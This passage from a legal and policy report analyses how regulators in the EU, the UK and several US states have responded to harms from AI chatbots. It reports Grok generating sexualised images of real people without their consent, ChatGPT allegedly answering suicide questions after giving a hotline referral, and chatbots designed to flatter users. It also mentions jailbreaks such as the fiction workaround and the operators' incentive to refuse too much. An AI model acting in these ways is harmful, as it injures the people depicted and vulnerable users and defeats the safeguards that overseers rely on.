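The periods overlap, so the totals can't be added. The Times also found that Grok had posted only about 300,000 images in the nine days before December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. That timing makes it hard for the company to call the requests unforeseeable, though it doesn't prove that Musk's post caused the surge.

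The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images, sorted them with the help of an AI tool, and scaled up the result. Its figure for children rests on roughly 100 images in the sample. Because of sampling error, the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, and that range doesn't account for mistakes about a person's age.

The researchers' definition of "sexualised" included adults in underwear or swimwear. They didn't examine the prompts, so they couldn't tell how many images showed a real person who had not consented. Three million is thus an estimate of sexualised images, and the number of illegal ones was probably much lower. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is more certain than the sample allows. However, the estimates cover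 only images on X and exclude those people made privately in Grok's separate app and on its website.

### What xAI changed

On January 9, 2026, X limited Grok's image tool on the network to paying subscribers, who could still use it to undress strangers in photos. On January 14, the company announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. These applied to "all users, including paid subscribers", according to PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*. The company also said Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).

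The number of sexualised images on X fell, but Grok remained easy to misuse. Later in January, Reuters journalists gave it clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and told it that the people in them had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 prompts and for 29 of 43 in a second round about two weeks later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. The test was small and the reporters chose their own prompts, but it suggests that refusing was technically possible.

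In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website. People were also publishing guides to getting around the new restrictions, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had acquired xAI in February, estimated in its stock market listing documents that the legal risks connected with Grok exceeded €460 million.

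### Who answers for the request

At the start of January, X's safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content "will suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). In November the company went further, saying that people had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that prosecutors should pursue them. xAI had already sued a user in July, accusing them of making child abuse images with Grok.

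This argument is partly right. A person who uploads a classmate's photograph and asks for a nude has chosen the victim and knows what the picture is for, and it would be absurd to excuse them because the chatbot complied. But the comparison with uploading fails because an uploader brings X an existing picture, whereas Grok makes a new one and, on X, also publishes it from its own account. In 2025, a Hamburg court had already held xAI responsible for a false statement by Grok.

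Some users probably did circumvent Grok's safeguards, especially after January 14. At the peak, however, a plain request was often enough, and a company can't fairly complain that users got around a safeguard it didn't have.

Regulators in Europe ask what X did to assess and reduce the risk before it released the feature, so a guilty user doesn't settle the matter. A practical reason for this approach is that the January 14 change applied to every user at once, while prosecutors have to identify offenders one by one, often behind anonymous accounts or in other countries. Prosecutors also depend on the company for evidence. xAI sends reports of AI-generated abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, but the center has said that more than 90% of them are useless because key information is missing, according to Harrison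 Dupré. To hold users responsible for the images, xAI would have to include enough information in its reports for the police to find those users.

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and its subsidiaries on November 23, 2026, alleging that the weak safeguards were deliberate. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard protections to attract users to a lagging product, and that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". If the states prove these allegations, it would make little sense to call the users' behavior misuse, because they were doing what the company hoped they would do.

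### The European Commission's case against X

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms. A platform is generally liable for illegal material that a user posts only if it knows about the material and fails to act. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also look for "systemic" risks in their own design, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, and reduce them. The European Commission enforces these extra duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

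The European Commission opened its Grok case on January 26, 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the network, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is also examining whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before deploying Grok functions with a critical impact on the network's risks. If X owed that report and did not send it, X broke the law before any user typed a request, and what users did later could not excuse the violation.

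Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of the three yearly risk reports X has produced under the Act assessed Grok. One report described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it. Her reading seems sound for the version that replies to posts on X, since it shares the network's accounts, audience and pages. It is less clear whether the separate Grok app also counts, and the Commission's case concerns only Grok's functions within X.

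She also cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, which suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Headcount alone doesn't prove that a safeguard was inadequate. But the Act requires measures in proportion to the risk, and Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, according to an estimate cited in the same article.

The case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote on December 3, 2026. The Commission fined X €120 million under the Act in December 2025, but for other breaches, including a misleading use of blue checkmarks. X is challenging that fine in court, and the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's challenge, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The Commission can expect the same resistance to any fine over Grok. Vergnolle thinks a weak outcome would damage the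 Act well beyond this case, because no content is more clearly illegal than child abuse images.

### Ofcom's case and the gap in British law

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12, 2026, under the Online Safety Act of 2023. Under this law, services that let users share content with each other must assess the risk of illegal material, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the service.

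The case was still open on October 14, 2026, when Ofcom last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, in which it tells a company which duties it thinks the company has broken. It had found that some pornography on X was still visible to account holders who had not proved they were adults. X fixed this fault, which Ofcom said was not directly connected to the Grok reports. Ofcom then set aside the duties that specifically protect children, without making findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content. It planned another update before the end of the year.

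The investigation covers X but not the separate Grok app. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not regulate a chatbot at all if the chatbot meets three conditions:

- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users;
- it does not search several websites or databases for its answers;
- it cannot generate pornography.

Even when a chatbot fails one of these tests, the Act covers only some of its output. If a chatbot creates an image without searching the internet, the image is generally covered only if users can share it with each other through the service or if it is pornographic. For pornographic images, the company must check users' ages, which protects children from seeing the image but doesn't protect the person shown in it.

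X's duties on illegal content apply when a man uses Grok in a reply on X to create an image undressing a colleague, but not when he makes the same image in the separate Grok app and keeps it on his phone. Ofcom said in February that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks.

The law has no such gap for the man himself. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime in Britain, and since February 6, 2026, creating one or requesting its creation has been a crime too. So for the separate app, the Online Safety Act left things much as X says they should be, with the user responsible for the illegal image and the company under no safety duty to prevent it.

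The government agreed that this was a loophole. In mid-February it announced that it would use a crime bill then before Parliament to make all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content. Separately, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, began investigating X and xAI under data protection law on February 3. It is examining how xAI developed Grok, how the companies deployed it, and whether they had safeguards against harmful images made from people's personal data.

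### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act has a similar problem with chatbots, because it was written for social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The Commission could act on Grok under the law because Grok is part of X. ChatGPT isn't part of a comparable network, but it can search the web.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties this brings, which include assessing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being.

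ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. But many conversations involve no search, and it is uncertain whether the duties extend to them. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. X's duty to assess Grok may depend on the same term, so a decision on Grok could help settle how much of ChatGPT the law covers. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) argues that the designation covers only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information.

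A conversation about a user's own despair, like Adam Raine's, may never trigger a web search. On the narrow view, OpenAI would then have to assess the risks of the links ChatGPT finds but not the risks of months of private conversation.

Stan also points out that the platform label would have given OpenAI a safe harbour, or protection from liability for content that others supply. That protection might not have helped much, because a chatbot writes its own answers. The same difficulty arises with Section 230. The EU's AI Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, whether or not the model searches the web.

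### California and the countries that blocked Grok

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on January 14, 2026. Two days later he sent the company a letter demanding that it immediately stop creating and distributing non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material, and gave it five days to show what it had done. The letter states his view of the law, but it is not a court's finding and imposes no fine. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes those two states' suits as the first by any state against SpaceX over Grok, so California's investigation had apparently not led to a lawsuit by late November.

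Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of January 10, before Ofcom opened its case, and the Philippines followed within days. India sent X a formal notice demanding that it stop the spread of sexual AI images, and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*.

The blocks were short. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access later in January after the company promised new safeguards, and Indonesia did so conditionally on February 1. By then the company had already announced its restrictions for all users. Because several governments were pressing it at once, we can't tell how much the blocks contributed. They did hurt the company within days, which neither European investigation had done by the autumn. But a block also cuts off people who use the chatbot harmlessly, and it doesn't establish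 what the company did wrong. Musk accused the British authorities of looking for an excuse for censorship. Daisy Dixon, whom users had repeatedly undressed with Grok, replied that this deflected from "systematic violence against women and girls", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*.

### Banning the tool

Platform laws apply to services where images spread. They may not cover an undressing app that sends an image to only one customer, so Britain and the EU have turned to regulating the tools themselves.

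The British government said in December 2025 that it would ban nudification apps, and it put the ban into the same crime bill. Ministers said the ban would target tools designed to create intimate images without consent. That description fits a single-purpose app, but Grok also writes essays and draws cartoons. In January, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, asked whether such a ban would cover a multi-purpose tool like Grok.

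The EU's ban, an addition to the AI Act, took effect in the first week of December 2026. The version the European Parliament adopted in March banned systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. To deal with the multi-purpose problem, it exempted systems with effective measures to stop users from creating such images. Under a rule like that, a company that blames its users still has to show that its measures were effective. People will argue about what counts as "effective", and a sensible test would be how much effort an attacker needed. A tool that undresses people on a plain request would fail, while one that a specialist broke after many hours might pass.

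Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced the one it had. Her criticism is fair for X, since the Commission could act against Grok's public replies without a new ban. It is less convincing for small undressing apps, which have too few users for the Digital Services Act's risk duties and may not host public posts.

The United States has concentrated on publication and removal. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' content must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty.

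The Act helps a victim who finds a fake nude of herself on X, because she no longer has to persuade the company that the picture breaks its rules. But she has to find it first, and the duty to remove the picture does not require a developer to stop its model from making another. At the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated, Grok posted more than half a million sexualised images every 48 hours.

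Many of those pictures would not qualify for removal anyway, because the Act's definition of an intimate image generally requires nudity or sexual conduct. A woman whom Grok has put in an ordinary bikini would have to rely on X's own rules or on other laws, although the picture may humiliate her about as much as a nude one would.

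## State laws on companion chatbots and the attorneys general's suits

Laws on intimate images cover one kind of output, but American states have also begun to regulate whole conversations, especially those between chatbots and teenagers. California's SB 243, in effect since January 1, 2026, is a good example because most of the other states' laws contain versions of its provisions.

### What SB 243 requires

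The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The definition depends on what the system can do, regardless of how the company advertises it, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes this coverage as less certain, because people can disagree about when repeated exchanges become a "sustained" relationship.

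Exempt bots include those that companies use only for customer service, productivity or similar tasks; video game characters that can't discuss mental health, sex or anything outside the game; and smart speakers that don't form relationships with their users.

SB 243 imposes its duties on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to people in California, which is normally the deployer. A developer that only supplies the model behind another company's app seems to have no duties under the law, although it may know more than the deployer about how the model fails.

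An operator's central duty is to maintain a crisis protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Without one, the operator may not let the chatbot talk to anyone, adult or child. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line, and the operator must publish the protocol's details.

Referring a user to a hotline probably isn't enough to comply with SB 243. If a chatbot gives the number and then answers the harmful question anyway, as Adam Raine's parents allege ChatGPT did, it has still produced the content that the operator's protocol should prevent. But the law requires operators to "maintain" a protocol and doesn't specify how often it must succeed. A company whose safeguards failed in one long conversation could argue that it complied because its protocol was sound.

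The operator must also tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, and must warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 as passed in 2025 also requires it to tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images or urging the user to engage in sexual conduct. An operator that never finds out its users' ages can therefore mostly avoid these rules for minors.

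Starting July 1, 2027, operators must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the data. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that the software detects distress better or that more distressed people are using it. Operators also don't have to count the conversations in which the chatbot made a referral and then answered anyway.

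Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, lawyers' fees, and damages equal to the actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In a lawsuit over a death, the actual loss would far exceed $1,000, so the minimum matters mainly in small cases that lawyers would otherwise be unlikely to take. It is unclear what counts as one violation, so if an operator had no protocol and a user held 300 conversations with its chatbot, the minimum might be $1,000 or $300,000.

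SB 243 may help families more in an ordinary negligence suit. California courts generally presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety law and so caused the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. A family that could prove an operator had no working protocol would then have much less left to prove.

### Adam's Law and the other bills of September 2026

On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children from technology, and Maria Raine, Adam's mother, joined him at the press conference. *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly a third of teenagers said talking with an AI companion was at least as satisfying as talking with friends.

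The most important of the bills for chatbots is SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It replaces SB 243's three rules for known minors with a much longer list. An operator must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone, so it can no longer avoid the rules by not knowing which users are minors.

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the bill's full text. The default settings limit a child to one hour of chat at a time and two hours a day, turn off push notifications, and prevent the chatbot from using earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing things such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be human, or discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern.

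The rule on memory addresses OpenAI's admission that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. For users aged 16 and 17, an operator may turn memory on by default only if it has effective controls against this weakening, such as limits on the length of exchanges.

Under the California statute, an operator that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, described a stricter rule, under which an operator must alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

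Once the operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves, a stricter rule requires it to notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Adam Raine told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts in two weeks, so under this rule OpenAI might have had to notify his parents after the first. Lawyers will argue about whether a company "knows" what a user has told only its chatbot.

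According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), no other American law requires operators of companion chatbots to carry out a comprehensive risk assessment for children and submit to independent child safety audits. Operators must complete the assessment before releasing any new or substantially changed chatbot. The first audits are due by January 1, 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. Character Technologies, whose app Sewell Setzer used, would presumably have been exempt.

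Adam's Law lets public prosecutors seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. One negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost an operator up to $500 million. A harmed child can also sue, but only for actual losses, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. The law doesn't include the $1,000 minimum that SB 243 provides. A family can't sue merely because the operator skipped its risk assessment.

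Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. Earlier versions would have required operators to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk to minors, and would have let families seek punitive damages (CalMatters, 2026). OpenAI supported the law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools".

California's old rules for minors seem to lapse on January 1, 2027, while most of the new ones start on July 1, so teenagers there may have less protection for six months than they had in 2026.

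Newsom also signed a ban on making and selling toys for children under 16 that contain companion chatbots, after reports of plush toys that gave instructions for lighting matches and finding knives. The ban lasts four years, according to DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site. Another new law, AB 1609, covers customer service chatbots, which SB 243 leaves out. It requires businesses with more than $500 million in revenue to disclose when a customer is talking to a chatbot and to let the customer ask for a human, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

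### Twelve states compared

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The number depends on the definition, since at least eight other state laws deal only with chatbots that offer mental health care. Many more proposals failed or are still pending. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year.

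All twelve laws require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, detect talk of suicide or self-harm, and refer the user to help. In the table, "relationship" means the law covers chatbots with human-like features that keep up a relationship with the user. "Any conversation" means the law covers any chatbot that simulates human conversation, apart from exempt business and other narrow uses.

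| State | Chatbots covered | Minors and age checks | Crisis duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Relationship | Determine every user's age or protect everyone as a child (from 2027) | Detect and refer; for a child in imminent danger, notify a parent or connect to a crisis line | January 2026; most of Adam's Law July 2027 |
| Colorado | Any conversation | Must estimate age | Detect and refer; escalate repeated or severe cases | 2027 |
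| Connecticut | Any conversation | No chatbot for minors if it is foreseeably capable of listed harms | Detect and refer, including for physical violence | January 2027 |
| Georgia | Relationship | Must estimate age where sexual content is a risk | Detect and refer; escalate repeated or severe cases | 2027 |
| Hawaii | Relationship, with no business exemption | Extra rules for minors | Detect and refer; evidence-based measurement | By September 2026 |
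| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Any conversation | Extra rules for minors | Detect and refer | 2027 |
| New York | Relationship | No extra rules | Detect and refer | November 2025 |
| Oregon | Relationship | Extra rules for minors | Detect and refer; escalate using clinical best practices | 2027 |
| Rhode Island | Relationship | No extra rules | Detect and refer | 2027 |
| Washington | Relationship | Extra rules for minors | Detect and refer | 2027 |

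The laws also differ in who can enforce them and in the penalties they carry. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day. PPC Land reports that Connecticut's penalties also reach $15,000 a day, and $25,000 per violation when minors are involved. Oregon lets injured users claim at least $1,000 per violation, much as California does under SB 243. Washington lets injured users sue under its general consumer protection law.

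Oregon's escalation rule comes closest to the facts of *Raine*. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has given crisis resources, the operator must have a further intervention ready that is based on clinical expertise, so it could not defend itself by pointing to the number of times the chatbot referred the user to a hotline.

Colorado's attorney general proposed detailed rules on August 11, 2026. The state's law requires "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating age for any publicly available conversational AI service, and companies wanted to know what that means. Eichen and Leong read the draft as accepting largely the same techniques as California. California's proposed regulations allow facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. They would not accept users'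 own statements of their age or age limits in the terms of use. OpenAI's rule that Adam Raine needed a parent's permission would therefore not count as an age check.

### Reasonable measures or no foreseeable capability

Most of these states ask operators to take reasonable measures against certain outputs. Connecticut instead bars an operator from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* lists eight kinds, including romantic or sexual exchanges, encouraging self-harm, and steering users away from professional help. The list also covers unpredictable rewards, which keep users hooked as slot machines do.

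The difference matters most when a teenager gets around the safeguards. Suppose a 15-year-old wants a chatbot to encourage her while she starves herself, which both Connecticut and Adam's Law list as a harm. The chatbot might comply when she asks outright. It might refuse at first, then comply when she says she is writing a story. Or it might comply only after she pastes in a new attack she found online, which took an expert many hours to devise.

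Under a reasonable-measures law, a court would examine what the operator had done beforehand, and how hard the girl had to work would be evidence of the operator's care. If a plain request worked, the operator would have trouble showing that its measures were reasonable. Claiming that a request is for fiction is a well-known workaround, so an operator that never tested for it would probably lose too. If the girl used the new attack, the operator would have a good legal defence if it had tested thoroughly and its safeguards matched those of its competitors.

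Under Connecticut law, any violation would occur when the operator makes the chatbot available to minors, before a user tricks it into the forbidden behaviour. The state doesn't have to prove harm, so the operator can't defend itself by arguing that the trick broke the link between its conduct and the harm. The state can also use the trick as evidence that the chatbot was already capable of that behaviour.

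Read literally, this standard might keep nearly every general-purpose chatbot away from Connecticut's teenagers, because no company can yet rule out jailbreaks. A court could avoid that result by reading "reasonably foreseeable" to mean foreseeable when ordinary teenagers use the chatbot. That reading would still cover the story workaround but might exclude the expert's attack. Connecticut's standard would then be fairly close to those of the other states, though an operator would still be liable for a predictable failure even if it had made reasonable efforts to prevent it.

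A company could also base a defence on the word "encouraging". A chatbot that writes a story about a girl who starves herself has not necessarily encouraged its user to do the same. Connecticut's attorney general would have to show that the chatbot can be made to urge the behaviour, and a fictional description of it might not be enough.

In October 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a California bill with a similar standard. It would have barred operators from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms. Newsom wrote in his veto message (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto AB 1064*, 2025) that the bill might unintentionally keep minors from using chatbots at all. He promised to work on another bill, and Adam's Law, which followed a year later, requires reasonable measures instead.

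Connecticut's standard seems best suited to features that a company chooses to build, such as unpredictable rewards or a romantic mode. An operator can leave these out, so it makes sense to ask whether its product has them. But nobody can completely remove a language model's ability to produce a harmful sentence. For that kind of harm, operators can meet a reasonable-measures standard, although they won't know exactly what it requires until courts have decided some cases.

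### Suing without a chatbot law

A state can sue a chatbot company without having a chatbot law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. The eight coordinated their suits and use the same lawyers, but each sued in its own state's courts, so nine courts may consider many of the same claims. Of the nine states, only Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are among the twelve with companion chatbot laws, and their laws don't apply until 2027.

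The eight suits mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The states argue that OpenAI created an appearance of safety not only through its statements but also through its largely abandoned nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and an app store rating for ages 12 or 13 and up. Their examples of harm include help with violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice, and encouragement of delusions.

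The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and designed its models to flatter users and imitate emotion so that people would depend on them. Iowa has a separate count about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

User manipulation could reduce or defeat the family's claim in *Raine*, but it has a different role in a deception case, where the wrong is what the company told a parent. If the statement was misleading when the company made it, a teenager's later trick cannot change that. The attorneys general use such tricks as evidence, noting in their complaints that some guardrails are easy to get around. If a company advertises a product as safe for teenagers and then blames a teenager for getting past its safeguards with one sentence, it comes close to admitting that the advertisement was wrong.

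OpenAI still has defenses. Courts usually treat vague boasts as sales talk that no reasonable customer takes literally, so the states will need to point to specific statements of fact. The company has also published warnings that its safeguards can fail. And "safe" doesn't mean unbreakable, just as parents don't expect a child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle to survive a hammer. The effort needed to defeat a safeguard therefore matters here too, as evidence of whether the company told the truth.

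These claims are also more likely to survive two defences that hinder private plaintiffs, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising and Section 230 doesn't cover a company's own marketing. The states can sue even if no user has died or been injured, so they may avoid long disputes about whether a chatbot caused a particular suicide.

But a deception claim has to be based on something the company said, so a company that promised nothing would be harder to sue, even if its chatbot was worse. Laws such as Adam's Law reduce that advantage by making operators publish a child safety policy and a summary of their audits. Prosecutors can then compare the safeguards a company describes with what its chatbot does.

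OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. In October 2026, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, rated it an "unacceptable risk". The group found that the chatbot did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). A state could compare this sort of evidence with the company's advertising, though a tester's rating doesn't prove deception.

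### The fight over exemptions

Technology companies have tried to write the safety rules in the new laws so that they exempt some of the companies' key products, according to NPR's report *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026).

There is a reasonable case for exempting products such as spreadsheet summarisers, which have little need for a suicide protocol, and small firms would have to pay for one with no benefit. But people use the same general-purpose chatbot for different things. Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for homework and was confiding in it within months. An exemption for study aids or search tools, if based on the company's intended use, could have covered the conversations that led to Adam's Law.

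SB 243 limits its exemptions fairly well. It exempts productivity bots only if companies use them for nothing else, and its exemption for smart speakers ends once the device sustains a relationship or tends to produce emotional responses. Voice assistants that run on newer language models could soon lose that exemption, so their makers have a strong interest in broader exemptions in other states' laws.

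### Age checks and privacy

A company has to check the age of every user, including adults, to identify the children. Some adults have no government identification, and others will not want to show their face or passport to use a chatbot they consult about an illness or an affair. Facial analysis also misjudges ages, particularly those of people close to 18.

California relies first on an age signal. Under a separate state law, a phone's operating system will collect the user's age when someone sets up the account and give each app only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, so the chatbot company doesn't need an identity document. But the signal may be wrong on a shared tablet, and it can't establish the age of someone who reaches the chatbot through a web browser. Companies use the more intrusive methods in those cases.

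An operator can skip age checks by giving everyone the protections for children, but few are likely to accept a two-hour daily limit for paying adults. Closing SB 243's loophole for operators that don't know their users' ages therefore means that users lose some privacy to age checks.

Teenagers have their own reason to worry about privacy, because the chatbot may alert a parent who is a danger to them. Adam's Law partly addresses this by saying that an operator should not send the crisis alert if it could put the child at risk of serious harm, and must tell the child when it does send one.

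### Blocking too much

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, led the opposition to AB 1064 with an argument that also applies to Connecticut's law. Most teenagers who ask for tips on healthy eating can use the answer, but someone with an eating disorder could take the same answer as encouragement. The model can't tell them apart unless the user mentions the disorder. If the operator is liable whether or not the user mentions it, its safest choice is to refuse the subject or exclude minors.

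This objection applies less to laws that require reasonable measures, because an operator that answers an innocent question sensibly has acted reasonably. Adam's Law also makes clear that operators may still give children suitable information about abuse, neglect and bullying. But operators have some incentive to refuse too much, because they are penalized for harmful answers and not for turning away a worried teenager.

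A teenager who meets too many refusals or reaches the two-hour limit, which covers only chatbots under one operator's control, can also switch to a rival's app. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, and notes that companion apps for romantic roleplay are popular with them. The group cites this risk as a reason for binding rules on every company. It is equally a reason to enforce the rules against small apps first, before the best-known chatbots become so restrictive that teenagers leave them.

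### Free speech

Companies can also challenge these laws under the First Amendment. The court in *Garcia* left open whether chatbot output is speech. If it is, minors have some right to receive it. The Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children in 2011, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check their visitors' ages.

Some provisions of Adam's Law are more vulnerable in court than others. Time limits and the ban on push notifications apply whatever the chatbot talks about, and courts review such rules less strictly. States can usually require plain factual disclosures, such as a notice that the chatbot is an AI. The rules against excessive praise and simulated romantic interest are probably the weakest, because they target what a chatbot expresses. California would have to defend them as protecting children from a manipulative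 product, and a judge who regards the output as ordinary speech may not accept that. Under both California statutes, if a court strikes down one provision, the rest stay in force. A company that wants to eliminate them would therefore have to defeat each part separately or persuade Congress to override them all.

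## American statutes and bills on misuse: reasonable care, disclosure, intent or strict liability

Adam's Law and similar statutes regulate chatbots' conversations with children and people in crisis. American legislators have also tried to write broader rules on AI misuse. California's legislature first voted to require reasonable care and later settled for disclosure. Texas punishes developers only for harm they intend, and a bill in the US Senate would treat AI systems as products that can be defective.

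A hypothetical case makes the differences clear. A hacker tricks a leading model into helping with an attack on a power grid, and the attack causes $2 billion in damage. The developer says the hacker alone is to blame.

### Reasonable care: California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would "cause or materially enable" a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A single death like Adam Raine's would not have counted as a critical harm.

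Because of the word "enable", the developer would have had duties about attacks that other people carried out with its model, including the one on the power grid. It would have had to take reasonable care beforehand by securing the model against theft, building in a way to shut it down, and writing a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities. But it would not have had to pay for every such attack. As under other laws that require reasonable care, a court could have compared the developer's safeguards with those of its competitors.

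SB 1047 also covered models altered by others. Its definition of altering a finished model expressly included "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse", and the developer would have had to describe how its tests took this possibility into account. Anyone who retrained a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model and taken on the duties for it.

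Read literally, the bill extended the original developer's duties to a retrained copy only if the retraining had cost more than $10 million, although people can remove a model's refusals for far less. Legislators presumably meant $10 million as an upper limit, but a court would have had to decide whether to read it that way.

These rules posed the greatest risk to developers that publish their models' weights. Before release, they would have had to consider what others might do with copies of the models, although the bill did not require them to shut down copies on other people's machines. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, argued in June 2024 that only products built for particular customers should create liability, not the base models underneath them. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse legally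 and morally indefensible, although he opposes making them liable for all misuse.

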